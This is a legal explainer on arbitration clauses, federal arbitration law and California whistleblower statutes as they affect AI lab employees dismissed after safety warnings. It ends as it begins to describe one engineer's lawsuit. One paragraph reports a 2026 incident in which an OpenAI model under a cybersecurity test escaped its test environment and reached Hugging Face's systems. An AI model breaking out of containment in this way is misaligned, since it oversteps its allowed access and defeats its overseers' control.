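# Access to the courts for AI lab employees dismissed after raising safety concerns, when their contracts require arbitration

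## The dismissal, the clause and the two points at which a judge can step in

An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Many American employers include one in the papers new employees sign, and so do some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An employee who believes they were dismissed for warning that an AI system is unsafe can file a lawsuit and have a judge or jury decide why the company dismissed them. But if the employee signed an arbitration clause, the company can ask the court to send the case to an arbitrator, who decides that question in private.

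On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued in a California state court, as Berg (2026) reported in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Kim alleges that he repeatedly told executives that releasing the chatbot Grok without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" unlawful results. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he says that the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings to the team. Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which now owns it, had commented when the article appeared. The article mentions no arbitration clause, but if Kim's contract has one, the company may well begin by invoking it.

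### Employment at will and its exceptions

American employment law starts from a rule that favours the employer in a case like Kim's, known as employment at will. Section 2922 of the California Labor Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* reproduces, lets either party end a job that has no specified term by giving notice. In Guz v. Bechtel (2000), an employee argued that every contract carries an implied duty of good faith, so a company cannot dismiss people arbitrarily or in breach of its own policies. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the implied duty governs how the parties carry out the terms they agreed and cannot add new ones. If the contract allows dismissal for any reason or for none, an arbitrary dismissal does not breach it.

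A dismissed engineer therefore needs an exception to the at-will rule. Showing that the warning was correct or that the company behaved badly is not enough. One exception is a retaliation claim, which rests on a statute that forbids employers to punish employees for a particular kind of report (a protected disclosure). Another is a claim of dismissal against public policy, which California judges developed through case law.

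The leading case on the public-policy claim is the California Supreme Court's *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980). Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years when it dismissed him in 1975. Arco's personnel records listed the reasons as "incompetence" and "unsatisfactory performance". Tameny alleged that the sole reason was his refusal to press service stations into an illegal price-fixing scheme. Arco conceded that such a dismissal would be unlawful but argued that Tameny could sue only for breach of contract. The court held that the duty not to dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime comes from the law, not the contract, so the employee can sue in tort (the law of civil wrongs). A tort claim can bring the employee more money than a contract claim, because damages can include compensation beyond lost pay and punitive damages.

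Later decisions narrowed the claim. The employee must point to a fundamental policy that benefits the public at large and that a constitutional or statutory provision already expressed at the time of the dismissal. The California Supreme Court's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998) applied that test to facts close to those of an AI safety dispute. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for a manufacturer that supplied Boeing. He alleged that the company shipped parts that had failed inspection, and that he objected to supervisors and the company president but never to a government agency. The company closed his night shift in 1991, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him while keeping some less experienced inspectors. California's whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, did not then protect complaints made only to the employer (the Legislature has since extended it to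 many internal reports). The court still voted five to two to let Green's public-policy claim proceed, because federal air safety regulations carried out the aims of a safety statute.

Two cases that the court reviewed in Green show the limits of public-policy claims. An employee who told management about a supervisor's history of embezzlement had no claim, because the information served only the employer's interest. An employee who complained that the company had breached its internal practices and collective bargaining agreements also had no claim. A safety warning at an AI lab could resemble Green's complaint or either of these, depending on whether a law requires what the company failed to do or the company had only promised to do it.

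An employee with a good legal basis must still prove the reason for the dismissal, and employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. A dispute like that depends on emails and the credibility of witnesses, so it matters a great deal who weighs the evidence and how much of the company's correspondence the employee can obtain.

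### An invented example

The following case is invented, and it serves as a running test of the rules.

An engineer works at a private AI lab in San Francisco, in a job with no fixed term. The engineer earns a salary of $400,000 and holds $1.5 million in unvested equity, which the engineer will own only after further service. On 2 February 2026 the engineer writes to a manager that the company left dangerous test results out of its published safety report. On 13 March 2026, 39 days later, the company dismisses the engineer. The contract's broad arbitration clause covers any dispute that arises from the employment or its end. In a variant, the company's shares trade on a stock exchange and everything else is the same.

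The 39-day gap between the email and the dismissal is short enough to suggest a connection, though it does not prove one. Like Green, the engineer wrote to a manager rather than an agency, so the claim depends on law that protects internal reports. A year's lost pay and the lost equity total $1.9 million, which is enough to make a lawsuit worth bringing and worth contesting. The variant in which the company is listed on a stock exchange matters because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) protects employees of listed companies who report fraud and has its own rule against arbitration clauses.

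### What the Federal Arbitration Act does

If the engineer's case goes to arbitration, the engineer files a demand, usually with an organisation that administers such cases, and the two sides choose an arbitrator, often a retired judge or an experienced lawyer. The two sides exchange documents, generally fewer than in a lawsuit. The arbitrator holds a private hearing and issues a final decision, called an award. The engineer still brings the same legal claims, and the arbitrator can normally grant the same kinds of damages as a court.

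Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) in 1925 because American courts had refused to enforce many agreements to arbitrate. Its central provision, section 2 of the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), makes a written arbitration clause in a contract involving commerce "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract. Under section 3, if an employee sues over a matter that the clause covers, a federal court must on request pause the trial until the arbitration has taken place. Under section 4, the employer can also ask the court to order the employee to arbitrate, and the judge must do so if satisfied that the parties made the agreement and that one of them has not honoured it. If the employee disputes ever having made the agreement, the court holds a trial on that question alone, with a jury if the employee asks for one. State courts follow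 their own procedure for such requests, but section 2 binds them as well, as the Supreme Court held in Southland v. Keating (1984).

For many years, employees could argue that none of this applied to them. Section 1 of the FAA excludes the employment contracts of sailors, railway staff and any other "class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". Read broadly, those words cover almost everyone, including a software engineer whose product sells in every state. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by five votes to four in Circuit City v. Adams (2001, text on FindLaw). Adams had signed an arbitration clause when he applied for a sales job at an electronics shop. When he later sued for discrimination in state court, the company asked a federal court to stop the lawsuit and compel arbitration. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers only transportation workers. The majority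 reasoned that if it covered all workers in commerce, Congress would have had no need to mention seamen and railroad employees. The engineer in the invented example moves no goods, so the FAA applies.

### Why a state cannot simply ban the clause

The attorneys general of 22 states objected in Circuit City that this reading would override state laws protecting employees from arbitration clauses. The majority did not deny this but replied that the objection was really to Southland. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law, and the Supreme Court has interpreted what counts as a conflict broadly.

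A court may refuse to enforce an arbitration clause on grounds that apply to contracts generally, such as fraud or unconscionability (the defence that a term was imposed unfairly and is unfairly one-sided). It may not rely on a rule that applies only to arbitration, or on one that does not mention arbitration but targets its defining feature, the surrender of a trial in court. The clearest recent statement of this equal-treatment principle is Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Kindred Nursing Centers L. P. v. Clark* (2017), a dispute about nursing homes. Kentucky's highest court had ruled that a person holding a power of attorney for a relative could not sign an arbitration clause on the relative's behalf unless the document expressly gave that power, because the clause surrendered the constitutional right to a jury. The Supreme Court struck the rule down seven to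 one. The families argued that the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) governs only the enforcement of clauses and lets states decide how people enter into them. Kagan answered that a state could then declare everyone incompetent to sign an arbitration clause, which would make the FAA meaningless.

California Governor Jerry Brown vetoed two bills, in 2015 and 2018, that would have stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. He considered both contrary to federal law. The Legislature then passed Assembly Bill 51 (AB 51), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed. AB 51 made it a crime for an employer to require applicants or employees to give up the right to go to court over certain employment claims, but it left any signed clause fully enforceable. The drafters hoped that because the law never invalidated a clause, it would not conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA).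 This had the odd result that an employer could be prosecuted for requiring a clause and still enforce it against the employee.

Business groups sued before AB 51 took effect, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with them. Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote for the majority that California lets employers impose other non-negotiable terms, such as those on pay or drug use, and that punishing them only for requiring arbitration discourages arbitration agreements just as effectively as refusing to enforce them. Judge Carlos Lucero dissented, arguing that the FAA assumes both parties consent, and that a law protecting consent before anyone signs differs from the Kentucky rule, which cancelled agreements people had already made. The dissent has some force, since consent means less when an applicant must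 sign or lose the job. The same three judges had upheld much of AB 51 in 2021, before Judge William Fletcher changed sides. In January 2024, after the second decision, the trial court permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 51 against arbitration clauses that the FAA governs.

This means that a California statute protecting AI whistleblowers can give the hypothetical engineer a claim, but the state has little power to guarantee that a court will hear it. Congress does have that power, and in 2022 it amended section 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act to allow an exception for disputes about sexual assault and sexual harassment. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bar arbitration clauses signed before the dispute.

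### Before the arbitration and after the award

Lawyers use "judicial review" to mean two different things here. The first is that a court hears the dispute itself. Whether it does depends on the motion to compel arbitration, the employer's request that a court send a filed lawsuit to an arbitrator. The judge decides whether the parties agreed to the clause, whether it covers the dispute, and whether a contract defence or a federal statute defeats it, but not why the company dismissed the engineer. Some contracts leave even some of these questions to the arbitrator. If the engineer defeats the motion, the lawsuit continues and the court decides the whole case.

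"Judicial review" can also mean that a court examines the arbitrator's award. The FAA lets the winner ask a court to confirm the award and the loser ask for vacatur, an order setting it aside. The grounds for vacatur are few and mostly concern misconduct, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the contract grants. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is generally not enough.

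The history of the public-policy claim suggests how much it matters whether a judge or an arbitrator decides the case. The trial court threw out Tameny's tort claims. Green also lost in the trial court, but the Court of Appeal revived his case after doing its own research and finding the aviation regulations that became the foundation of his claim. Had an arbitrator ruled against either of them, the decision would ordinarily have stood. If a trial judge wrongly concluded that the invented engineer's email had no legal protection because it went to a manager and not to an agency, an appeal court could correct that error of law. After the same error by an arbitrator, the engineer would probably lose the whole claim, although California courts allow a narrow exception for some statutory employment rights.

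The majority in Circuit City saw real benefits in arbitrating employment disputes, and an employee who mainly wants compensation, quickly and without publicity, may prefer it. But a safety dispute also matters to people outside the case. A trial would put the argument about the missing test results into a largely public record, subject to orders protecting trade secrets, whereas an arbitrator could award the engineer the full $1.9 million without anyone outside the hearing learning what the tests had found.

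## What an AI lab's arbitration agreement says

AI companies rarely publish the contracts their staff sign, so outsiders usually learn the terms only when someone sues. OpenAI, however, has posted an undated *Arbitration Agreement* on its website that sets out in full the terms its job applicants accept.

An applicant accepts the arbitration agreement by submitting the application or ticking a box on the screen. OpenAI doesn't sign the agreement but commits itself by issuing it. If the company hires the applicant, the agreement also covers the employment and its termination. An engineer who loses the job after a safety dispute may therefore have accepted the terms years earlier, before receiving an offer. The two sides can change the terms in a later contract.

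The agreement binds the company too. If OpenAI accuses a former employee of taking trade secrets, an arbitrator makes the final decision. OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and affiliated companies can also enforce the agreement, so a dismissed engineer cannot easily reach a court by suing a manager instead of the company.

### Covered and excluded claims

The agreement covers legal claims that arise from the job application, the job or its end, as broadly as the law permits. Its examples include whistleblowing, retaliation, health and safety, and fraud. It covers claims under federal and state statutes and under common law, the law that judges develop through cases. The invented engineer might bring a retaliation claim under the Labor Code and a claim like Tameny's that the dismissal violated public policy, and both would go to an arbitrator. Because the agreement names whistleblowing,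 the engineer would have little chance of arguing that it doesn't cover the dispute, as employees sometimes do when a clause is vague.

The agreement excludes six kinds of dispute, four of which have little to do with safety warnings. These four are claims for workers' compensation and similar state benefits, claims for benefits under federally regulated employee plans, certain claims against defence contractors, and disputes about sexual assault or harassment if the employee prefers a court. Even in these areas, OpenAI required arbitration of retaliation claims where it could. An injured employee can seek workers' compensation through the usual state process but must arbitrate a claim that the company punished them for seeking it.

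The remaining two exclusions matter more to a safety whistleblower. One exempts Sarbanes-Oxley claims that the Act bars from arbitration. The other exempts any dispute that "an applicable federal statute expressly states cannot be arbitrated" or cannot be covered by an arbitration clause signed before the dispute arose.

Only a federal statute triggers that last exclusion. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code from January 2026. Claims under those protections arise under state law, so an OpenAI employee would have to arbitrate them. That would probably remain true even if California amended SB 53 to forbid arbitration, because the amendment would not trigger the exclusion and the FAA would very likely override it, as it overrode AB 51.

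If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with the proposed ban on arbitration clauses, claims under the Act would immediately fall within the exclusion in OpenAI's agreement, without OpenAI having to amend it. The ban would override the arbitration clause even without the exclusion, but the exclusion would leave OpenAI little room to dispute this.

The wording of the federal law would matter a great deal, though. In CompuCredit v. Greenwood (2012), consumers relied on a federal statute that required credit repair companies to tell customers they had a right to sue. The Supreme Court held that this language did not bar arbitration. If a federal AI whistleblower law gave employees a right to sue but didn't mention arbitration, OpenAI's staff would probably still be bound by their arbitration agreements.

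An employee may have both covered and excluded claims. If the hypothetical engineer's company is publicly traded, the engineer might argue under SOX that the incomplete safety report misled shareholders, and under SB 53 that the company punished a protected disclosure about safety. OpenAI's agreement sends covered claims to arbitration even when the employee combines them with excluded ones, as far as the law allows. The engineer could then have to prove the same 39-day sequence to both a court and an arbitrator, who might reach different conclusions. Whether a court must accept this split depends on the federal statute involved.

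### Who decides whether the clause is valid

OpenAI's agreement contains a delegation provision, which gives the arbitrator, rather than a judge, exclusive authority to decide whether the agreement is valid and enforceable, which disputes it covers, and whether a party has given up the right to rely on it. An engineer who thinks the agreement is unfair would therefore normally have to make that argument to the arbitrator. The Supreme Court accepted provisions of this kind in Rent-A-Center v. Jackson (2010), although employees can challenge the provision itself.

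OpenAI left a few questions to the courts. A judge decides disputes about the 2022 federal law on sexual assault and harassment claims, as that law requires. A judge also decides the validity of the agreement's ban on class actions and of its limits on claims under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf. OpenAI probably wants a judge to rule on the class action ban because the class action would go to court if the ban fell, and a company facing a very large claim has good reason to want a judge whose errors it can appeal.

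The delegation provision also applies to later contracts between OpenAI and the employee, unless one of them expressly restricts it. A dispute at X, formerly Twitter, shows why a company might want this. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, X Corp. Can't Make Ex-Twitter Officer Arbitrate Claims* (2025), Leslie Berland, Twitter's former chief marketing officer, signed an arbitration agreement and later signed stock award agreements that specified where disputes should be heard. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the later agreements controlled under California law, so Elon Musk and X had to defend against her claims in federal court.

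AI engineers often receive much of their pay in equity, and the hypothetical engineer has $1.5 million of it. An equity contract that sends disputes to a court could help such an engineer, as one helped Berland. OpenAI's wording would let the arbitrator decide which contract governs, but courts might not honour that term. In Coinbase v. Suski (2024), the Supreme Court held that a court must decide which of two conflicting contracts applies when only one of them delegates the question to an arbitrator.

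### Agencies and temporary court orders

The agreement leaves employees free to report to, and file claims with, government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Labor and law enforcement. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who files a claim with an agency. That promise would not cover the hypothetical engineer, who wrote only to a manager.

The agreement also lets federal agencies decide a claim and award remedies, even if the claim would otherwise go to arbitration. It has no equivalent term for state agencies. An employee could still complain to the California Labor Commissioner, whose office handles retaliation complaints under the Labor Code and could investigate. But OpenAI could argue that only an arbitrator may finally decide the claim.

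Either side may also ask a court for a temporary order while the arbitration is under way. The applicant must show that without the order the award might come too late to have any effect, or that the order would enforce an agreement meant to prevent irreparable harm. The second ground is more useful to the company than to a dismissed employee because it covers confidentiality agreements. The judge may consider the strength of the case, but only to decide whether to grant the temporary order.

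A lawsuit against Meta tested how much a similar term helps employees. Meta announced about 8,000 layoffs in 2026. In July, 26 of the people selected asked a federal court to keep them in their jobs until arbitrators had ruled. They alleged that AI tools had scored staff in ways that disadvantaged people who were disabled or had taken medical or family leave. Meta denied this and said managers made the decisions. CNA's *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers* reported that the employees argued their arbitration agreements did not apply to requests for temporary relief.

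Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order. He accepted that the employees had raised serious questions but found, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, that an arbitrator could later compensate most of their losses with money, including lost health insurance and unvested equity. He thought only the loss of immigration status, which threatened four of them, was likely to be irreparable. Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that in August Orrick was still sceptical of a longer-lasting order. On that reasoning, an arbitrator would decide the invented engineer's claim for $1.9 million in lost pay and equity, however sudden the dismissal.

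### From the demand to the award

An OpenAI employee starts a case by sending the company a written demand that sets out the claims, the facts and the remedy sought. The employee must send it before the legal deadline for filing a lawsuit. A 30-day cooling-off period follows, during which either side can insist on a settlement meeting by phone or video. The employee must take part personally and may bring a lawyer.

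If the hypothetical engineer sent a demand on 1 April 2026, 19 days after the dismissal, the cooling-off period would end on 1 May. If the two sides held a settlement meeting on 29 April, they would not begin choosing an arbitrator until 29 May, 30 days later. An employee who skips these steps risks a court order halting the arbitration.

The two sides first try to agree on an arbitrator, and may exchange lists of at least five names. If that fails, JAMS, a private company that administers arbitrations, supplies seven names and each side strikes the ones it rejects. If they must then strike the remaining names in turn, a coin toss decides who goes first. The arbitrator must be a lawyer experienced in employment law or a retired judge, but does not need to know about AI.

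Before the hearing, each side may depose (question under oath) up to three people with knowledge of the facts, as well as the other side's experts. Each may also send the other up to ten written questions and request documents. The ordinary limits in federal court are ten depositions and 25 written questions. In the invented case, the engineer would want to question at least four people: the manager who received the email, the executive who approved the dismissal, the personnel officer who recorded the reason, and whoever left the test results out of the report. The engineer would have to drop one or persuade the arbitrator that the fourth deposition was needed. The agreement sets no fixed limit on document requests, and the company's internal messages may be better evidence than the depositions.

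Much can depend on the exchange of evidence in arbitration, as the Meta case shows. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) reports that Orrick observed that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened" and expected this exchange to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. A dismissed safety engineer is in much the same position, since the company holds most of the records that would show why it dismissed them.

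OpenAI pays the arbitrator's fees and any other costs that a lawsuit would not involve, and the employee pays no more than the fee for filing a court case. Each side pays its own lawyers unless the law under which a claim succeeds lets the winner recover those costs. OpenAI's payment of the arbitration costs removes one of the main financial obstacles to arbitration, but critics object that arbitrators have reason to favour companies that use them repeatedly. Brian Markovitz, a lawyer who specialises in wage and discrimination cases, made that objection to Black about the Meta employees' prospects.

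The arbitrator must explain the factual and legal basis for the award in a written opinion. A losing employee can then see why they lost before deciding whether to ask a court to set the award aside.

The arbitrator's opinion is not binding in disputes between OpenAI and other employees. If an arbitrator found that the company had dismissed one engineer for objecting to hidden test results, a colleague dismissed for the same objection would have to prove the case again. The agreement also forbids class actions and combining different employees' claims. Two engineers who signed the same warning and lost their jobs on the same day would have separate hearings, possibly before different arbitrators.

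OpenAI's agreement does not require employees to keep the arbitration or the award secret, and it expressly leaves them free to discuss retaliation claims. A separate confidentiality contract could still stop an engineer from disclosing the test results.

Under one of the last terms, the FAA applies first. If it does not apply, the Delaware Uniform Arbitration Act does, and the law of the place of arbitration applies only if neither act does. Arbitrations take place in San Francisco unless the parties or the law provide otherwise, so California's arbitration law usually ranks third. This could matter to an employee who wants a California court to review the award.

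### What other AI companies require

Meta also makes signing an arbitration agreement a condition of employment. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling* (2025) quotes one that Rachel Jamison signed in March 2021. It covers all existing or future disputes related to her recruitment, employment or separation from the company. Jamison sued in 2024 for race and sex discrimination, retaliation and wrongful termination. She relied on the 2022 harassment law to stay in court, but Judge Maurice Leiter found that her complaint described discrimination, not sexual harassment, and proposed to send the whole case to arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) reports that a federal judge in New York reached a similar result for a former Meta manager's retaliation claims.

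Meta does not always succeed in forcing employees' suits into arbitration. *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers* (Gina Kim, 2026) reports that a California judge refused in January 2026 to send a former engineer's suit to arbitration. The engineer alleged a hostile work environment and discrimination against white men.

Meta's agreement has also included a ban on disclosing arbitration results. Ferras Hamad, a software engineer, claimed that the company dismissed him in February 2024 for investigating the removal of pro-Palestinian posts. According to AZA, the law firm that represents him, a California judge found the ban unconscionable because it shielded arbitrators' decisions from public scrutiny and Meta had shown no legitimate commercial need for it. AZA has an interest in presenting the ruling as a victory. The dispute concerned whether people outside the hearing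 may learn what the arbitrator decided, which also matters to the public in safety cases.

An employee can also agree to arbitration when leaving a company. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, signed a severance agreement with an arbitration clause in 2017 and later published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. According to her court filing, Wynn-Williams (2026), *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Meta began an arbitration on 7 March 2025, and on 12 March the arbitrator issued an interim award that bars her from promoting the book. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that she had taken part in the arbitration for too long before challenging the award in court, according to Atkins (2026), *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*. A dismissed engineer who is offered severance pay therefore has reason to check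 the new contract for an arbitration clause.

In November 2018, after thousands of employees had walked out over its handling of sexual harassment, Google stopped requiring arbitration of harassment claims. *Facebook, Following Google, Ends Policy Against Handling Sexual Harassment Claims in Court* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that Facebook, now Meta, made the same change within days. Google then dropped mandatory arbitration for all its employees' disputes from March 2019, but did not require the staffing firms that supply many of its contract workers to do the same. A Google employee dismissed today over a safety warning should be able to sue without first fighting a motion to compel arbitration.

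Microsoft said in December 2017 that it would no longer enforce arbitration clauses against employees who brought sexual harassment claims. Its public statements do not make clear whether any of its staff must arbitrate a retaliation claim today.

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, uses arbitration agreements. In spring 2025, a Los Angeles judge tentatively ordered SpaceX employees to arbitrate their individual pay discrimination claims, according to the Daily Journal's *SpaceX wins tentative ruling to send pay bias claims to arbitration* (2025).

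An arbitration agreement can also expose the company to large fees, as happened at Twitter, now X, which Musk combined with xAI in 2025. Thousands of Twitter employees had signed an arbitration agreement before Musk bought the company in 2022 and dismissed at least half the staff. Fortune (2023) reported that by July 2023 about 2,000 former employees had turned to arbitration, and that a lawsuit accused the company of refusing to take part. The dispute was largely over who would pay JAMS, the arbitration provider. *Former Twitter Employee Files Motion to Compel Arbitration* (Graham, 2023) describes a former employee who asked a court to make the company arbitrate. *Musk's X Corp. Resists Twitter Layoff Battles as Risks Spread* (2025) put the company's potential fees in the millions of dollars.

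Alan Rosa, a former X executive, sued in New Jersey over his dismissal. A federal judge held that he must arbitrate even though X had repeatedly objected to paying for a private proceeding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Can Arbitrate Suit Over Former X Corp. Executive's Firing* (2024). A promise that the employer will pay, like the one in OpenAI's agreement, therefore protects employees less if the employer can delay payment and still keep the case out of court.

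Anthropic's terms for employees do not appear to be public. The company publishes its *Independent Contractor Agreement*, but that governs outside consultants who decide how to do their work, and it does not show what employees sign.

xAI's terms are not public either, and the evidence about them is ambiguous. In August 2025 the company sued a departing engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court for allegedly breaching a confidentiality agreement and taking trade secrets, and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) demanded a jury trial. That does not show that its employees are free to sue. Many arbitration agreements make an exception for trade secret disputes, and an employer can also choose not to invoke its own clause. Devin Kim's lawsuit may settle the question, since he is suing both xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge. If the companies want an arbitrator to hear his case, they will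 have to show the judge the agreement he signed, as Meta did with Jamison's.

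## Whether general whistleblower law protects a safety warning

Whether a judge or an arbitrator hears a case like Kim's, the employee loses unless some law forbade the company to punish them for the warning. In California, employees usually rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, a whistleblower statute that applies to every industry. The Legislature last amended it in 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026), and SB 53 left it in force.

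According to FindLaw's copy of the section, subdivision (b) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to certain recipients, if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of law. For an AI safety engineer, the hardest part of qualifying for protection is usually finding a law that the company was breaking, but a warning to the wrong person can also go unprotected.

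### Who may receive the warning

Section 1102.5 protects employees who report to a public agency, including the police, to someone above them in the company, or to a colleague who has the power to look into the violation or put it right. It also protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or colleagues with no authority to act, so it does not protect an engineer who gives test results to a newspaper, even if the results are alarming.

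In Green's time, the statute did not protect reports to supervisors or internal investigators, and the Legislature added them only in 2013. Courts still disagreed about whether an employee "discloses" anything to a boss who already knows about the problem. Justice Liu settled the question for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). A bartender had complained to a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her for three shifts, and he dismissed her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The Court of Appeal held that she had disclosed nothing because the owner already knew. Liu answered that to disclose can also mean to make something openly known, and noted that California landlords must disclose dangerous mould even to tenants who can see it.

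The decision matters in AI labs, where safety engineers often warn managers about test results the managers have already seen. Under the Court of Appeal's reading, a company could have defended itself by proving that it already knew about the danger.

The section also applies whether or not reporting problems is part of the employee's job. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety evaluator who reported a fault was only doing the work it paid for. It also covers an employer that acts because it believes the employee may disclose something, so a company risks liability if it dismisses an engineer to prevent a call to the state attorney general.

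Section 1102.5 does not restrict an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. Emailing a manager inside the company should not violate that confidentiality, but an engineer who copies unpublished test data to a personal account before calling an agency gives the company another reason for the dismissal. A 2016 federal statute protects confidential disclosures of trade secrets to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, though it does not excuse every way of obtaining the documents.

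### A dangerous system may break no law

An employee can be wrong and still have reasonable cause, which means that they believed the company was breaking the law and that a reasonable person with the same information could have believed it too. The employee also does not have to cite the law when raising the concern. In Ross v. County of Riverside (2019), a prosecutor told his superiors that the evidence did not support a murder charge, without naming the legal rule he thought the county was breaking. The appeal court let his claim go ahead.

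But the section covers only violations of state and federal statutes and of local, state and federal regulations. It does not cover breaches of a company's own safety policy, of a promise to a government summit, or of a consensus among researchers about what is prudent. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali and colleagues recount the signatories' objection that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, while the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

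Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had predicted this and told a manager. Computer crime laws mostly punish people who intend to break in, and OpenAI did not intend to. The employee would have disclosed a serious danger, but quite possibly no violation of the law.

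Refusing to do something is legally riskier for an employee than reporting it. Subdivision (c) protects a refusal to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, without mentioning reasonable cause. The appeal court in Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles (2019) therefore required the employee to show that the activity would actually have broken the law. An engineer who mistakenly thinks a model release is illegal may be protected for reporting that belief, but not for refusing to carry out the release.

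### Proving why the company dismissed the employee

Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets out what each side must prove, and favours employees more than most American employment law does. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons.

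The Legislature adopted this rule in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but some courts kept using an older test the U.S. Supreme Court had devised for discrimination cases. Under that test, once the employer gives a legitimate reason, the employee must prove that the reason is a pretext. *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022) ended the use of that test for section 1102.5 claims. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's hardware stores. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours customers had not ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the mistinting but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson's evaluations, and some months later it dismissed him for poor performance.

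Lawson had missed sales targets, and the trial court ruled against him because he could not show that PPG's reason was a pretext. Kruger held that he did not need to, because an employee meets the initial burden by showing that retaliation contributed to the dismissal, even if the employer also had a genuine reason. PPG warned that the rule would send meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that the Legislature had chosen the standard and could change it.

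Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that an engineer's warning contributed to the dismissal, and also 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway in a round of cuts. Under section 1102.6 the engineer wins, because 60% is enough to prove that the warning contributed, but the company needs clear and convincing evidence, which requires a high probability, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. Under the older test the engineer would probably lose, because the cuts were genuine.

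Employers can still win by showing that they would have dismissed the employee anyway. In Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento (2022), an appeal court upheld a judgment that the county had won without a trial, because the county had strong evidence that it would have dismissed the employee for misconduct. In Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs (2024), a jury found that whistleblowing had contributed to a dismissal but that the department would have made the same decision without it, so the employee recovered nothing.

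The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) added a rebuttable presumption to section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which favours the employee's claim if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the protected activity. Section 1102.5 has no such presumption. Section 98.6 forbids punishment for a long list of protected acts, including those that section 1102.5 covers, so an employee who wants the presumption should plead both sections.

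The presumption applies if the employer "engages in any action prohibited by this section within 90 days", but section 98.6 prohibits a dismissal only if the employer acted because of the protected activity. Read literally, this wording would require the employee to prove retaliation before the law would presume it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) more sensibly described the bill as creating a presumption of retaliation when a negative action follows within 90 days, and courts have good reason to prefer that reading. The bill also doesn't specify what the employer must do to rebut the presumption. Under California's Evidence Code, some presumptions disappear once the other side produces contrary evidence, while others require it to disprove the presumed fact.

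The OpenAI safety executive dismissed in January 2026 had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" for the company's chatbot and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI says that neither had anything to do with her dismissal, which it still attributes to sexual discrimination, an accusation she denies. Under California's order of proof, she would have to show only that her objections played a part in the dismissal, not that the discrimination complaint was invented. Sayidali and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that almost no one can prove that the dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her over the complaint alone, such as when the colleague made it, who investigated, and what happened to other managers who faced similar accusations. She would also have to connect her objections to some law, which may be easier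 for child safety than for much of what worries AI researchers.

### Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim's complaint against xAI and SpaceX shows how lawyers try to present safety concerns as suspected violations of law. The account that follows is his, and it has not been tested at trial.

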